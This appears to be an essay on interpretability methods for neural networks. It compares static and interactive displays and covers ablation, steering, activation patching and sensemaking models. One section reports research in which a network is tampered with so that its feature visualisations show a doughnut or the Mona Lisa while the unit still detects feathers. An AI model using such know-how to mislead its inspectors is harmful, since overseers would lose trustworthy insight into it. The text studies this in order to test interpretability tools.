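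Two recent papers raise a different doubt, about the features of sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to them. Researchers often score a feature by how well an explainer's description of it predicts where it is active. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got scores surprisingly similar to those from a fully trained transformer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised either the directions of an autoencoder's features or the patterns in which they activate. The randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

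The labels may be correct despite these results. A feature labelled "apostrophe" may respond to apostrophes even in a random network, because the network receives different input for an apostrophe than for a comma. A tidy list of examples doesn't show whether the model learned to represent what the label describes or uses it for anything.

### Synthesised images from altered networks

A network can be altered so that the images synthesised for its units show almost anything, with little or no loss of accuracy on photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) combined a feather unit and a doughnut unit in the image classifier Inception-V1. They added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthesised image and silences one of the two units accordingly. The combined unit responds to feathers in photographs, but an image synthesised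 for it shows a doughnut. They also made units yield images of the Mona Lisa. Changing the images for the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy from 69.146% to 68.744%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer yield nearly identical images with no change in accuracy.

This happens only if somebody tampers with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues say they don't know whether it will become a realistic threat. Their test on an untouched Inception-V1 is more relevant to ordinary use. For each class, they compared the activations that the synthesised image and real photographs produced in each layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. This means that the network processes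 a synthesised cat differently from photographs of cats in most layers, even though both lead to the "cat" output.

They concede that a synthesised image may differ from a photograph in low-level detail, but they expected agreement in layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude from this that such images don't explain how networks process natural ones. This conclusion seems a little broad, since they tested only the last-layer images of one network.

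They also prove a more general result. A synthesised image shows roughly where a unit's activation is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0 on the same black image and 1 on the same picture of a cat, but one gives 0.9 for every dog and the other gives 0.1. Their synthesised images would be identical. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation on other inputs from these two images can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, 0.5. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that the images are misleading for a typical unit. They recommend using synthesised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and also looking at activating examples, though these can be manipulated too.

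The tampered network and the random-weights test bear on the conclusion of the four-step argument without relying on premise 2, because in both cases the researchers changed the network rather than the choices behind the picture. The tampered network shows that a pattern can change while the network's behaviour on photographs stays the same. The random-weights test shows that a pattern can persist even after random weights replace the trained ones.

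### How far printed remedies go

None of the remedies so far requires interaction, so someone who prefers print can adopt them by printing more. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at plots for several perplexities. The random-weights test is a row of heat maps with some correlations underneath. Four lists of sentences would have been enough to expose the problem with unit 221.

Nylund and colleagues plot the median position of each point over many runs, or draw an ellipse to show how far the point moves between runs. Because a plot can be stable but wrong, they also add noise to the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious patches without much effect on the usual quality measures. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* compares each cell's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours in the original data and flags the cells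 where they don't match. Its method can also find the settings that leave the fewest flagged cells.

The number of extra pictures needed can be small. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines a method related to t-SNE that lays out graphs, such as networks of papers that cite each other. A setting called λ controls how evenly the method spreads weight over a point's neighbours. The study tried 16 values of λ on six graphs, always with the same starting positions, random seed and optimiser. Some layouts kept changing as λ rose, some soon settled, and others hardly changed. On the four datasets with class labels, trying just four values gave between 98.48% and 100% of the best score among the 16. However, that score measures how well the layout preserves the labelled classes, so only someone who already knows which classes matter can use it.

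This objection succeeds against a common use of the four-step argument. The argument shows that one picture isn't enough, but it gives no reason to prefer an interactive system to a planned set of pictures. If the alternative is known in advance, a printed comparison or a statistical test can usually check it, and a test doesn't depend on anyone's visual judgment. Interaction can even be useless, as with the impostor cells of Bergam and colleagues. A perplexity slider wouldn't expose them, because the possible layouts match at every setting, but one printed table of distances does.

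The remedies work less well for questions that people think of only after seeing the picture. The developer had no reason to sort her photographs by how much lawn they contained until she saw 40 similar mistakes. A reader who sees the list of songs for unit 221 will want to know whether the unit responds to songs, to quotation marks or to questions about meaning. To find out, the reader needs new sentences, perhaps the same question about a novel or about a song without the quotation marks, and four large datasets will contain the right comparison only by luck.

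Printing every possible plot isn't practical. With 12 layers, 5 perplexities, 4 datasets and 3 random starts, there are 720 scatter plots. If each plot has 1,000 points, it also has 499,500 distances between pairs of points that it might have distorted. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package for exploring such distortions. In a display like this, an analyst can examine only the distances from one suspicious point.

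A defender of print still has a good reply, which is that the developer could have written ten lines of code and made a second static figure. Nothing about lawns requires a mouse. What interaction changes is how long the next question takes and who is able to ask it. The person who made the figure has the network, the data and the code, and can follow up within the hour. A reader of the published paper often has none of these, so for her the figure is the end of the inquiry. An interactive version would help her only with questions that its designers provided for. It would also let her try 40 settings and keep the one she likes best, which is a good way to make false discoveries. (The author of a static figure can do this too, and the reader won't see the other 39.)

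### What fixed pictures do better

A static picture is the same for everybody. Two people who disagree about a cluster can point at the same dots, and a critic can cite the figure years later and know that it hasn't changed. Another researcher needs the data, method and settings to reproduce the picture, and would also need a record of every selection, in order, to repeat an interactive session.

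Mistakes are also easier to find in a fixed picture. Wattenberg and colleagues ran most of their examples for 5,000 steps and stated this in the article, along with the perplexities. They corrected the article in October 2016 after Laurens van der Maaten, one of the inventors of t-SNE, pointed out a problem with the plots in which the perplexity was larger than the number of points. The article has a permanent identifier for citations and a public list of changes. Its diagrams are interactive, so readers can check interactive work too if enough of it stays fixed and is published, though this takes extra effort that an ordinary figure mostly avoids.

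Static pictures are also good for comparison. In the printed rows of heat maps from the random-weights test, a reader can see at a glance that the gradient map loses its structure while the guided map stays the same. With a slider, the reader would see only one phase at a time and have to remember the others. An interactive system can also show the maps side by side, but that part of it then serves the same purpose as a printed figure.

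Static pictures are also well suited to the last step of an analysis. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* advises researchers always to test a hypothesis independently of the two-dimensional plot that suggested it, and not to run further computations, such as clustering, on the plot's coordinates. A static picture can usually show the result of such a test. The developer's finding, for example, consists of two error rates, which anyone with the photographs, their labels and the network can recalculate.

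## Kinds of interaction and what each can establish

More static pictures are enough if someone has planned the comparison in advance. To answer a new question, a reader has to change the display, the input or the network, and what she can conclude depends on which she changes.

### What counts as an interaction

An interaction is an action by the analyst that changes the display, the model's input or the model itself, such as choosing another layer from a menu. Leaning closer to a poster is not an interaction, because the poster stays the same.

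Other papers define interaction differently. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of the Role of Interaction in Information Visualization*, Yi, Kang and colleagues (2007) define an interaction technique as a feature with which users can manipulate and interpret a representation. By this definition a static image has none, though the paper also mentions people who rotate a poster or scribble on it, and a "passive interaction" in which only the viewer's understanding changes. In *The Science of Interaction*, Pike, Stasko and colleagues (2009) describe the manipulation of a visual interface as an "analytic discourse" through which people build and test knowledge. This works less well as a definition because it is a claim about what interaction achieves, which needs evidence.

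### Seven kinds

Yi and colleagues collected 311 interaction techniques from 59 papers and 51 systems. They first tried to group the techniques by mechanism, but found that very different mechanisms served the same purpose. For example, a user can relate two variables by putting them on the axes of a scatter plot in one program, or by sorting a table by one of them in another. They therefore grouped the techniques by what the user wants, and arrived at seven kinds. The right-hand column applies these kinds to the classifier that mistakes dogs for tennis balls.

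| Kind | What the analyst wants | Operation on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Select | To mark items and keep track of them | Mark the 40 similar mistakes in red before changing the layout |
| Explore | To see other items | Move across the scatter plot to a neighbouring group |
| Reconfigure | A different arrangement | Sort a layer's units by their activation on one photograph |
| Encode | A different appearance | Colour the dots by predicted class instead of correct class |
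| Abstract or elaborate | Less or more detail | Open a group of similar units to see each one |
| Filter | Only items that meet a condition | Hide photographs on which a unit's activation is below 3 |
| Connect | Related items | Click a dot and see the same photograph highlighted in another view |

Recent systems offer many operations like these. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present a program that lets the analyst abstract and elaborate by moving from coarse clusters of sparse autoencoder features down to small neighbourhoods. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a filter for models that process images and text together. The filter removes features that are active so often that they probably don't stand for anything specific.

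Yi and colleagues admit that their seven kinds of interaction overlap and do not cover every case. Clicking a neighbouring word in an online thesaurus, for example, counts as both exploring and connecting, while moving a baseline to compare bar heights fits none of the seven. They considered adding "compare" but decided it was a larger goal, which people reach by filtering, rearranging or recolouring.

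### View, input and model

None of the seven kinds changes the data. Yi and colleagues point out that far more data flows from a visualisation program to its user than the other way, so most techniques adjust the display. That suits a table of sales figures, because an analyst cannot rerun last year with different prices. But a network allows two more groups of interactions, because an analyst can give it new inputs and alter its internals.

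| What the analyst changes | What the program runs again | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The view | The display, and sometimes an analysis such as t-SNE | A pattern in what the network has already computed |
| The input | The network, with the same weights | How the network's behaviour depends on the input |
| The model | The network, with altered values inside | Whether the behaviour depends on the altered part |

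Changing the perplexity of a t-SNE plot counts as changing the view, even though the program has to compute a new layout, because the activations stay the same.

Suppose the developer suspects that one unit, number 88, responds to grass and makes the network label dogs on lawns as tennis balls. She first changes the view by filtering her 1,000 photographs for those on which the unit's activation is above 3. Of the 250 that remain, 240 contain a lawn, compared with 300 of the full 1,000, so high activations go with lawns in her photographs. If only 75 of the 250 had contained a lawn, the proportion would have been the same as in the whole collection and she could have dropped the idea. Changing the view can therefore refute a hypothesis. But lawns also go with daylight, open space and the colour green, and the unit might respond to any of these. She still doesn't know whether later layers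 use the unit.

She then changes the input by painting the grass grey in the 45 lawn photographs that the network got wrong. The unit's activation falls from about 4 to below 1, and the network now labels 30 of the photographs as dogs. As a control, she takes fresh copies and paints an equally large patch of background grey instead of the grass, and only 3 labels change. The weights and the other pixels were the same throughout, so changing the grass caused both the lower activation and the better labels. The lower activation may not have caused the better labels, because hundreds of other units receive the same pixels. She also can't yet separate the effect of the grass's colour from that of its texture.

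Finally she goes back to the original photographs and changes the model by setting unit 88 to zero for every input, which researchers call ablation. The network now gets 20 of the 45 right, so those 20 mistakes depended on the unit. This result alone wouldn't show that the unit responds to grass, since ablating a unit that responds to round yellow objects might also stop the network from answering "tennis ball". It also leaves 25 mistakes unexplained. Even if no label had changed, the unit might still contribute, because another unit could carry the same information.

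She can test her full hypothesis more closely by painting the grass grey while holding unit 88 at the activation it had on the original photograph. If the label returns to "tennis ball", that activation is enough to reproduce the grass's effect on the label.

The result of an ablation also depends on which inputs she tries. In the three-unit network from the first section, unit B is 0 on the photograph (1, 2), so ablating it there changes nothing. On a photograph with pixels (0, 4), the activations are (0, 1, 4) and the cat score is 2, and ablating unit B raises the score to 4.

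### Editing a sentence

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source program from Google that lets an analyst inspect a language model in a browser and edit its inputs. The views are coordinated, so when she selects a group of dots in a projection, a table next to it updates to show the model's accuracy for that group.

A view can be very informative when the data is well prepared. The Language Interpretability Tool paper includes a case study that uses Winogender, a collection of sentences in which only the gender of a pronoun varies. For occupations with fewer than 25% women, when the pronoun referred to the person with that occupation, the model resolved 83% of the male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of the female ones. The analyst only has to filter the sentences, because the people who wrote them had already varied the pronoun.

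In another case they had to vary the input themselves to learn how a classifier of film reviews handles negation. A search for "not" found 56 sentences, and the classifier was right about all of them. For one negative sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", heat maps over the words suggested that "not" and "ultimate" mattered most. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, while keeping "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive.

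Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" is more informative than deleting "not". A crude classifier that adds up a fixed score for each word could explain the effect of the deletion, because "not" might have a negative score. But the replacement could raise the total only if "worst" had a higher score than "ultimate", which would be odd. A fourth sentence, with "worst" and without "not", could rule out fixed word scores. If the prediction for it were negative, "worst" would also need a lower score than "ultimate", and no set of fixed scores could fit all four predictions.

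This still covers only one sentence about one film. The tool can produce more variants automatically, for example by swapping "great" for "terrible" or by translating a sentence into another language and back. But none of the variants would show which part of the network processes "not". Tenney and colleagues say their tool needs more code to support methods that manipulate parts of the model directly.

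### Systems that offer interventions

ConceptViz, a system for exploring sparse autoencoder features, offers all three kinds of change (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a user searches for "plant" and finds feature 983, which an explainer had labelled as referring to plants and related topics. One view compares how strongly each text activates the feature with how well the text matches the label. An outlier is about a plant in the sense of a factory, so the user suspects that the feature mainly tracks the word. The user then types in new text containing "plant", and the activations support this suspicion.

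The last step is steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. When the prompt describes walking into a beautiful garden, a positive multiple makes the model write more about plants, and a negative one shifts the text to the surroundings and feelings.

Li and colleagues conclude that the feature is associated with both the word and its botanical meaning. Steering provides evidence that the direction influences what the model writes. But a prompt about a garden makes botanical completions likely anyway, so it provides little evidence about whether the feature also represents the industrial sense. A prompt about a car manufacturer would have been a better test.

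Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied what people do when given such controls. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers examined two kinds of error in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, writing on an image overrode what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's predictions towards lower-status jobs. The participants first saw only a ranking of features by their contribution to the prediction, with example images, and then got a slider that multiplied a feature's activation by anything from 0 to 2.

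With the ranking alone, all eight participants looked for features that occurred alongside the error. With the slider, all eight ran at least one causal test and corrected both errors. Seven of them suppressed suspicious features, which tests whether the error depends on the feature. Only two amplified features they thought should have counted for more, which tests whether the feature is enough to produce the right answer. The ranking may have encouraged suppression because it put the features behind the wrong answer at the top.

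Better reasoning may not explain all of this, because the slider always came second, after participants had some practice, and both errors were easy to spot. One participant corrected the first error on the fourth attempt without having recognised the problem or the feature responsible, so a correction can succeed without giving the user an explanation. Three participants worried that changing one feature might affect others, and three pointed out that fixing one image doesn't guarantee anything about the next.

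*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser program of the same name that lets people without a background in machine-learning research run a version of the developer's combined test. The paper's example uses two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, which both stop just before the name of the city. For each prompt, the program draws a grid with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Each cell contains the token that the model would favour if its last step were applied at that layer. When the user drags a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid to the Colosseum grid, the program runs the Colosseum prompt again with that one activation replaced, a method called activation patching. In the example, patching a cell at layer 20 of a model with 70 billion weights changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

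That activation was therefore enough to switch the answer for this pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that the model stores the information only there, or that the same place matters for other pairs. To find out, researchers would repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompts. The same caution applies to interventions on larger structures, such as attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another.

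### A thousand heads and a printed library

A language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads produces 1,024 attention maps for each prompt, and looking at each map for ten seconds takes just under three hours. An attention map can suggest that a head matters for some behaviour, but testing this requires ablating the head, and testing every head individually takes 1,024 ablations.

Ablating one attention head at a time can miss heads that do the same job. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 to an output and the next layer uses only the larger contribution. Ablating either head leaves the output at 3, so neither seems to matter, but ablating both reduces it to 0. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar but milder effect. In models where two or more heads had a similar role, disabling all attention tended to affect accuracy on unfamiliar data more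 than disabling one head at a time.

The model's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. An analyst who clicked through them at ten seconds each would need about 36 weeks at 40 hours a week, while a script that took one second per pair would finish in six days. Testing every larger group is impractical even for a script, since there are more than 178 million groups of three, so researchers need a way to choose which heads to test together. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a case in which suppressing 32 heads that a method had linked to toxicity cut toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did.

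If the analyst only wants to know how much ablating each pair of heads lowers one score on a fixed prompt, all the results fit in one static picture. She needs one number per pair, and an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has room for all of them, with the single ablations along the diagonal. The number of experiments doesn't by itself require interaction. But if she also wants to see how each pair affects the attention maps of the other 1,022 heads, she would have about 535 million maps to examine.

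If a system can only change the view of a fixed dataset, every view it can reach could in principle be printed in advance. The interactive version would add no information to the full set of printouts, but it would let the analyst find a view faster and go straight from a selection to the related views. Yi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the time that people spend interacting and the space that many static images take up.

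When an analyst can type any prompt into a text box, there are too many possible results to print in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, and each has 1,024 attention maps and 523,776 possible pairs of ablations. Because this number is finite, an interactive system seems, in principle, to be only a faster way to look up pictures that could have been printed. A test is therefore no stronger for being run interactively, since the analyst could also write down a prediction and check it against a printed picture. The practical advantage of an interactive system is that it computes only the pictures she asks for, whereas printed pictures must all be computed beforehand.

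### Response time

If interaction mainly saves time, it matters how much delays affect the analysis. Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, tested this with 16 people experienced in data analysis. Each person spent up to 30 minutes exploring each of two datasets, 4.5 million check-ins on a location-sharing service and 140 million records of American flights, and said aloud whatever they found interesting. For one dataset, the program added half a second to each operation that had to fetch data. Liu and Heer varied the order and which dataset was slow, and didn't tell the participants about the delay.

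The same delay made a bigger relative difference to some operations than to others. Brushing, which means moving the mouse over one chart to highlight the matching data in the others, normally took 20 milliseconds and now took 520. Zooming went from 1,000 milliseconds to 1,500. (Liu and Heer had first tried adding a full second, but people in the pilot study found the program unusable.)

With the delay, participants moved the mouse less, brushed less often and saw less of the data. They also made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. They mainly missed findings that combined several charts, which depend on brushing. They didn't stop earlier or ask fewer questions, so boredom probably isn't the explanation. The delay had no clear effect on how often they tried to zoom. People who used the slow version first made fewer observations and generalisations in the second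 session, even though the delay was gone. Yet 6 of the 16 participants hadn't noticed a difference in speed, and 15 thought it hadn't influenced them.

The experiment measured how many findings people reported but didn't require them to check whether the findings were true, so a faster system might also lead people to false hypotheses faster. The study was small, and its data were unrelated to neural networks. Battle (2017), a later user study, found that delay changed people's analysis strategies, more so for those who already knew the subject, which would include most people who examine their own networks.

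Liu and Heer's program, imMens, stays fast by calculating summaries of the data beforehand, fetching those the user may need next, and keeping them in the browser. It can update 25 charts of a billion data points 50 times per second. Lecture slides from the University of Washington add the option of computing an approximate answer from a sample, ideally with bounds on the error. Systems for neural networks use similar methods. For example, the Language Interpretability Tool stores the model's predictions so that it doesn't have to run the model again when the analyst returns to the same sentence.

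Each of these methods limits the questions that an analyst can ask, or at least those that she can ask quickly:

- **Precomputation** covers only what the designers expected. The summaries in imMens combine three or four variables, so a question about five variables at once needs the original data. ConceptViz takes its activating examples from 36,864 stored text segments, and an analyst who cares about legal Latin may find none. Its search also compares her query with the explainer's descriptions, so she can miss a feature with a bad description.
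- **Sampling** can miss rare events. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.
- **Caching** saves time only for repeated requests. A new sentence or an ablation requires a new run of the model.

Changes to the view are the easiest interactions to speed up, but they establish the least about causes. An analyst who can brush instantly but must wait twenty seconds for an ablation may be tempted to keep brushing instead. Small networks largely avoid this problem because they can be rerun almost immediately.

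### Intervention without a display

Ablation and steering are arguably experimental methods, which need a comparison and a control, not a picture. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) used a script to ablate each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an older language model, and measure how much worse the model became at copying a repeated sequence of words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects using 100 sequences and tested them on 100 others. The controls were 1,000 random groups of five heads and another 1,000 groups from the same layers as the chosen heads. On the held-out sequences, the chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of the 2,000 control groups matched them. The whole analysis took 199 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor.

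The controls also limited what Huang could claim. The five heads mattered for copying, but ablating them also made the model worse at arithmetic, and a larger run gave no good evidence that their effect was specific to copying. Huang adds that setting a head's output to exactly zero puts the model in a state that never occurred during training, which may explain part of the effect. Replacing the output with its average would be a useful check, but the study didn't include it.

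Scripts can also run experiments that would be impractical to do by dragging cells. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) disables between 1 and 800 attention heads at a time. For each condition, it tests 1,000 cases that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong, then compares the results with those from disabling the same number of random heads.

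The objection is right about the evidence. The network performs the same computation whether someone starts an ablation with a mouse or a line of code, so the result supports the same conclusion. A display can also make errors harder to find. Huang had taken over existing code that was meant to ablate single heads, but it set values to zero after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs. The faulty and corrected versions had no heads in common among their top five. A button labelled "ablate head 7" could run the same faulty code, and the user would see a plausible change in the output. Huang's script includes tests that check whether it alters the right numbers.

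The display helps with work that a script can't do alone. The developer had to notice the lawns before a script could rank units by their effect on the mistake. A display also helps when a number can't capture the whole outcome. If steering makes a model's sentences about gardens ungrammatical, a person reading them will notice, but a script that counts plant names won't. Displays also let people who don't program run interventions. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy students use a code notebook to read a model's intermediate predictions. The students had little trouble thinking of questions and writing single prompts, but they had to read function definitions and chain commands together to answer even a simple question.

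Users of an interactive display still have to design their own experiments, however. The same students struggled to plan experiments from which they could generalise, and one generated more graphs than they could look at. Using a mouse solves neither problem. It seems sensible to look for candidates by hand and then test them with a script on new data, with controls. The Language Interpretability Tool makes this fairly easy because its components also run in a notebook or a script. Its browser display can handle only about 10,000 sentences at once, but outside the browser an analyst can repeat on 50,000 what she first tried on one.

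## How an analyst reasons with a display

An analyst who looks for candidates by hand chooses each step based on what she has just seen. Her reasoning forms a loop in which a hypothesis leads to an action, the action to a finding, and the finding to a revised hypothesis. Researchers have described this loop in several ways, and most of their descriptions explain how an analyst reaches a conclusion better than they explain how she reaches a wrong one.

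### Foraging and synthesis

The best-known description of how analysts reason is the sensemaking model that Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published in 2005 for intelligence analysis. Endert and colleagues divide it into two phases. In foraging, the analyst searches for relevant material and filters it, relying heavily on programs because there is too much to read. In synthesis, she builds an account of what the material means and tests it, relying mostly on her intuition and knowledge of the subject.

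*Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) lists the stages in more detail. The analyst takes material from outside sources, puts whatever looks relevant into a "shoebox", and moves the useful parts to an evidence file. She then arranges the evidence in a schema, a structure such as a timeline that makes it easier to draw conclusions. From the schema she develops a hypothesis and finally a presentation.

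For the developer whose network mistakes dogs for tennis balls, the 1,000 photographs are the outside source, the 60 mistakes are the shoebox, and the 40 similar mistakes she opened are the evidence file. Sorting the photographs by whether they show a lawn gives her a schema, and her hypothesis is that lawns cause the mistakes. She can return to an earlier stage at any point. For example, if she wonders whether dogs on lawns are simply further from the camera, she has to go back to the photographs and measure how large each dog appears.

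Endert and colleagues remark that most visualisation tools support either foraging (gathering evidence) or synthesis (forming and testing hypotheses). A printed list of activating examples is an extreme case because it gives the reader evidence but no way to test a hypothesis.

### Nested loops and Norman's gulfs

In 2014 Dominik Sacha and colleagues extended this model and separated what the computer does from what the person does. The computer part contains data, visualisations and models, where "model" includes any result of an automated analysis, such as a clustering. The human part contains three nested loops.

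The innermost of the three loops is exploration, in which the analyst acts on the system and makes findings, such as that 40 dots lie close together. The verification loop surrounds it. There, she picks actions that could test a hypothesis and interprets the findings as insights. "These mistakes have lawns in common" is an insight because it adds meaning to the dots. In the outer loop, knowledge generation, she decides whether her insights justify believing the hypothesis, and her new beliefs suggest further hypotheses. In an hour, she might complete the inner loop a hundred times and the outer loop once.

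Berret and Munzner point out that the 2014 model borrows two ideas from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied why people find machines hard to use. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the operations a machine offers. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know. In the model, the analyst crosses the first when she turns a hypothesis into actions, and the second when she turns findings into insights.

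Suppose the developer wants to know whether the mistakes would disappear without the grass. If her program only lets her zoom and filter, she can't find out, so she faces the gulf of execution. If it can repaint the grass but displays the result as a grid of 512 coloured squares, she can run the right test but still won't know the answer.

The gulfs of execution and evaluation don't cover every difficulty. A display can make execution easier by sparing people from writing code, but the philosophy students whom Lincroft and colleagues watched also struggled to plan experiments. That difficulty comes before execution, when a person turns a vague belief into a testable hypothesis.

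### Van Wijk's equations

Jarke van Wijk's model of 2005 describes the loop with three equations:

I(t) = V(D, S, t)

dK/dt = P(I, K)

dS/dt = E(K)

In the first equation, a visualisation method V turns the data D and the specification S into the image I that the viewer sees at time t. The specification includes every setting, from the layer and the perplexity to the colours. In the second, the viewer's knowledge K grows through perception P, at a rate that depends on the image and on what she already knows. In the third, she uses that knowledge to change the specification through exploration E. This produces a new image, and the cycle repeats.

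In a static picture, E is always zero, so the specification keeps its initial value and the image never changes. The viewer can still learn, because dK/dt doesn't have to be zero. Suppose an image contains 64 facts and a viewer takes in half of the remaining ones every minute. She knows 32 facts after one minute, 48 after two and 63 after six. Another viewer reads at the same rate but changes the settings every two minutes, so she sees three images in six minutes. If the images have no facts in common, she learns 48 from each, or 144 in total, though she leaves a quarter of every image unread.

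An animation of a projection has no third equation either, although its image changes.

*Human-Computer Collaboration for Visual Analytics* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes van Wijk's model as an economic one, in which a visualisation is worth the insight it provides. That insight varies between people because the viewer's existing knowledge, K, appears on the right-hand side of the second equation. Someone who knows how t-SNE works will learn something different from the gap between two clusters than someone who reads the gap as a distance. The equations also don't require that what a viewer adds to K is true.

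In these equations, the data stay the same while the analyst explores. With a neural network she can also produce new data, because the activations depend on the input x and on the model's internal values m. One could add a fourth equation, D = N(x, m), and let her knowledge change x and m as well as S. For example, she can change x by painting the grass grey, or m by ablating a unit.

### One pass through ConceptViz

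ConceptViz, the system with the "plant" feature, illustrates the loop well because its three stages (identification, interpretation and validation) correspond fairly closely to parts of it. It covers Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 26 layers. Each layer has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. In Li and colleagues' second scenario, a user wants to know how the model represents superheroes.

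**Identification** corresponds to foraging, or to the exploration loop in the 2014 model. The user types "superhero". A program turns the query and the explainer's description of every feature into vectors of 3,072 numbers, and measures how similar each description is to the query. It ranks the layers by how many of the 10 most similar features each one contains, does the same for the top 100 and the top 1,000, and averages each layer's three ranks. The user picks layer 11, which in van Wijk's terms changes the specification.

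The program can help with this step by suggesting a clearer query. When the user in the other scenario typed "plant", the program suggested adding "cultivation" and "agriculture". Monadjemi and colleagues note that Ceneda and others extended van Wijk's model to include this kind of guidance, so the specification no longer depends on the viewer alone.

During **interpretation**, the user forms a hypothesis from the findings. A map shows the layer's features as dots and highlights those relevant to the query. Some of the highlighted dots fall in a cluster labelled "individuals". There the user finds feature 6610, which the explainer had described as referring to superhero characters and their stories. The user now has a more specific hypothesis, that this feature represents superheroes.

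The map leaves a gulf of evaluation that analysts can easily miss, because the program uses UMAP to place features by the explainer's descriptions of them, not by their directions or activations. Neighbouring dots therefore represent features with similar descriptions, but those features may still behave differently inside the model.

**Validation** is the verification loop. The user enters prompts about superheroes, and the feature activates strongly on their names. The user then steers the model as it completes the prompt "My favorite hero is". Strong steering produces names such as Dr. Strange, while weaker steering produces more general characters. These results support the hypothesis.

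The user now repeats the process, selecting names like Superman and Batman and asking which other features are active on them. Three appear in clusters labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific", which suggests that the overlap may be a coincidence. This seems right for feature 12945, because the texts that activate it most are about unrelated things. Feature 9638 looks more promising, because it lies near 6610 on the map and the words that activate it most relate to heroic films. In further tests, it responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. In the knowledge generation step, the user concludes that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises.

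The conclusion about 9638 has good support, since the feature could easily have responded to Hercules but didn't. The conclusion about 6610 has less support, because a feature for heroes in general should also respond to Hercules, and the written account only describes testing 6610 with superheroes. Running the verification loop again for 6610, with the inputs used for 9638, would have been a better test.

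Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had worked on explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, each student had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 minutes to explore a topic of their choice. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings for the ten questions ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the system again.

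Li and colleagues did not compare the system with another tool, and they report no score for whether the students chose the right features. The ratings are therefore evidence that the students liked the system, but not that it led them to correct conclusions. Some comments suggest a risk that users keep trying until a result looks meaningful. Many students said they had made discoveries they weren't looking for, and one said that steering sometimes takes several attempts to yield a meaningful insight.

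### Linear stages and "justified belief"

Endert and colleagues report the criticism that Pirolli and Card's model is still somewhat linear, despite its loops. It describes how information moves from one form to the next, but explains little about how the analyst thinks of a hypothesis. In the superhero scenario, for example, the model doesn't explain why the user thought of the Hercules test, which was the most informative one.

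The data-frame model, an alternative by Gary Klein and others, starts from the analyst's current understanding, which they call a frame. She elaborates the frame when data fit it. When data contradict it, she questions it and then repairs or replaces it. The developer may have started with the frame that her network confuses dogs with balls when both are in the picture. The 38 photographs with a lawn and no ball contradict this, so she replaces the frame with one about backgrounds. The data-frame model explains why those photographs mattered, whereas the term "evidence file" only describes where she put them. The two approaches are compatible, and Endert and colleagues suggest that Klein's model would fit inside the one by Sacha and colleagues. The criticism seems right about the psychology, but it matters less when the models are used as a checklist of what a system should support.

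Berret and Munzner go further and argue that schemas come before any data. The analyst brings unstated schemas, and so did the people who collected the data. For instance, someone decided that each of the developer's photographs has exactly one correct label. If a photograph of a dog beside a tennis ball is labelled "dog", the answer "tennis ball" is a mistake only because of that decision. An analyst who never thinks about the labelling rule could spend a long time looking inside the network for the cause of such mistakes.

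Berret and Munzner also criticise how Sacha and colleagues treat knowledge. The model defines knowledge as "justified belief". Berret and Munzner find this definition inadequate and object that it doesn't separate tacit from explicit knowledge. Another problem is that a justified belief can be false, whereas the traditional definition in philosophy also requires truth. An analyst who believes in a cluster because she saw it clearly in a plot may therefore count as having gained knowledge, even if the cluster is noise.

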